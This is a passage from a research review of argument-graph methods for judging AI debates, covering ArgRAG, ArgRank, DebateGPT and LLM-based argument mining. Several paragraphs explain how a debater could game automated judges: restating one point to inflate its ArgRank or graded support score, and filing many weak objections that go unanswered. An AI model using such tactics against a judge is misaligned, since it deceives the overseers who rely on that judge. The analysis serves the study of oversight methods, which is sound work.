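Such conflicts were uncommon. With ten passages per question, the grounded extension contained every passage in 73 to 94 percent of cases, depending on the dataset, so in those cases the theory excluded nothing. On the dataset with the most conflict, credibility scores and the list of accepted passages together raised accuracy from 78.2 to 80.3 percent, while the list alone lowered it to 76.7 percent. In all six comparisons, ArgRAG, an older method that computes the strength of a claim directly from retrieved passages, scored 3 to 16 points lower than a language model that simply read the passages.

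Earlier reports were more encouraging. Sanayei and colleagues cite a 2024 system by Castagna and others in which an argumentation program guided a language model and improved its reasoning. Together, the results suggest that formal weighing can help a little when designers tailor it to the task, but otherwise does harm.

### ArgRank and DebateGPT

Most of these systems were built to check facts or predict decisions, but one early project applied argument graphs to AI alignment. *Elements of Computational Philosophy, Vol. I* (Bricman, Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues, 2023) proposed replacing the judge of a debate with a formula called ArgRank and training a language model called DebateGPT to score well on it.

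ArgRank starts with a small language model trained for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence supports or contradicts another. The model scores every pair of statements in the debate from 0 (full contradiction) to 1 (full support). The program then runs PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages by the links they receive from other highly ranked pages. Here a statement ranks highly if highly ranked statements support it. Each debater's score is the average rank of their statements, and the scores of all debaters add up to 1.

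For DebateGPT, the researchers had a language model play every side in many invented debates, scored each side with ArgRank instead of using human judges, and adjusted the model to make high-scoring statements more likely. They said they were less concerned about deceptive debaters than Irving and colleagues were, because they cared about how easily a position can be defended, even by deceptive means.

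The results were weak at each stage. The researchers first checked whether the inference models could tell valid reasoning from a common fallacy. A valid argument is "If the dog detects an intruder, it barks. It does not bark. Therefore it has not detected an intruder." The fallacy begins the same way but continues "It has not detected an intruder. Therefore it does not bark", which does not follow because dogs also bark for other reasons. Given 100 examples of each, the smallest model separated them moderately well, and the largest did no better than chance. When the researchers rearranged the sentences so that some valid arguments sounded odd, every model performed at chance. The models seemed to respond to whether a conclusion sounded sensible.

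Next they tested ArgRank itself on 35 debates of about five rounds, written with ChatGPT's help. Three team members judged each debate, and the majority verdict counted as correct. ArgRank matched 19 of the 35 verdicts (54 percent). The researchers also translated the debates by hand into ASPIC+'s premises and rules and computed the winner under grounded semantics. That winner matched the human verdict in 80 percent of cases.

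The second figure shows how much a good translation helps, but it overstates how well the theory does. Where two arguments contradicted each other, the translator had to decide which was stronger, often from information that neither side had mentioned. For instance, if the BBC forecasts sunshine and CNN forecasts rain, the translator has to decide which broadcaster is more reliable. The 80 percent therefore reflects a good deal of human judgment by the same small team that supplied the verdicts.

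DebateGPT beat the model it started from in 59 percent of 64 debates. That is about 38 wins, compared with the 32 expected by chance, and luck alone could easily produce that difference.

A debater could also game ArgRank by repeating itself. Suppose two debaters make two statements each, and every statement contradicts both of the opponent's, with a support score of 0.1. One debater makes two separate points, which neither support nor contradict each other (0.5). The other says the same thing twice in different words, so its two statements strongly support each other (0.9). With PageRank's usual settings, the debater who repeats the same point gets 58 percent of the total score and the other gets 42 percent.

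### From text to graph

All of these methods depend on argument mining, because Dung's theory starts from a finished graph. Two people may draw different graphs from the same transcript and then reach different verdicts under the same semantics.

Errors at this step can easily reverse the result. When Sanayei and colleagues asked their models to recover the connections in the play, the models found 63 percent of them with the best instructions, and only 56 percent of the connections they reported were real. Suppose a program has a 63 percent chance of finding each attack in the bridge dispute, independently of the others, and invents none. The full dispute includes the clerk's copying error, so the right verdict is that the case for the bridge fails. The program would reach that verdict only 48 percent of the time. In most of the failures it would miss the objection about the certificate,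 and in the rest it would find the register but overlook the error in it. Longer debates contain more places to make mistakes, though better models will make fewer of them.

Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics*, automate the whole process of turning a raw debate into a database that users can query. A user could ask for the most acceptable left-wing arguments on climate, for example. In their worked example, the first argument is that a carbon tax reduces emissions (starting strength 0.7). A second argument, that the tax raises costs for households and firms (0.6), attacks the first. A third, that the tax revenue can pay for renewable energy (0.8), supports the first. Under the graded semantics in the example, the first argument's final strength is 0.712, almost the same as its starting strength.

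The verdict therefore depends mostly on the starting number and the choice of semantics. ArgLLM's rule would give the same argument 0.76. In Dung's original framework, which has no supports, the argument would fail because nobody answered the point about costs. Alfano and colleagues take the starting strengths partly from the probabilities that the language model assigned to its own output. They report that this gives a more meaningful spread of values than asking the model for a score. But a model can assign a high probability to an accurate copy of a bad argument.

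A debater who wants to win can exploit each of these steps. Graded semantics add up support, so repetition helps here as well. If a claim starts at 0.5, a single supporting point of strength 0.3 raises it to 0.65 under ArgLLM's rule. Five versions of the same point raise it to 0.92, unless the program detects that they are the same. Length has no place in Dung's theory, but it can affect the result once a debate is translated into arguments. Under grounded semantics, five supports count for no more than one, but a single unanswered attack can defeat an argument, however weak the attack is. A debater could make a dozen bad objections and hope that the opponent lacks room to answer them all. Someone would have to remove the bad objections first, which is most of a judge's work.

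Henselmans and colleagues avoid the graph by having a judge mark a model's answers to fixed critical questions. Their two judge models agreed on whether a defence had failed in 89.6 percent of cases, and people settled the rest. Failures were associated with hedging but not with length, which is encouraging. But a model still has to decide first which type of argument the defence uses, because the questions depend on it.

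None of these experiments included a debater who tried to mislead the judge. Sanayei and colleagues used a play and a website, Han and colleagues used existing human debates and web pages, and Henselmans and colleagues had models defend their own verdicts. Bricman and colleagues came closest. They asked ChatGPT to write debates in which one side blatantly contradicted itself, so that the winner would be obvious, but found it very hard to make the model do so. The AI debate experiments do include debaters who defend wrong answers, but their judges read prose. A direct test would convert those debates into graphs and see whether judges who had the graphs were right more often. A harder test would train the debaters against the program that draws the graphs, since DeepMind's critic found its judge's bias toward long criticisms only through training.
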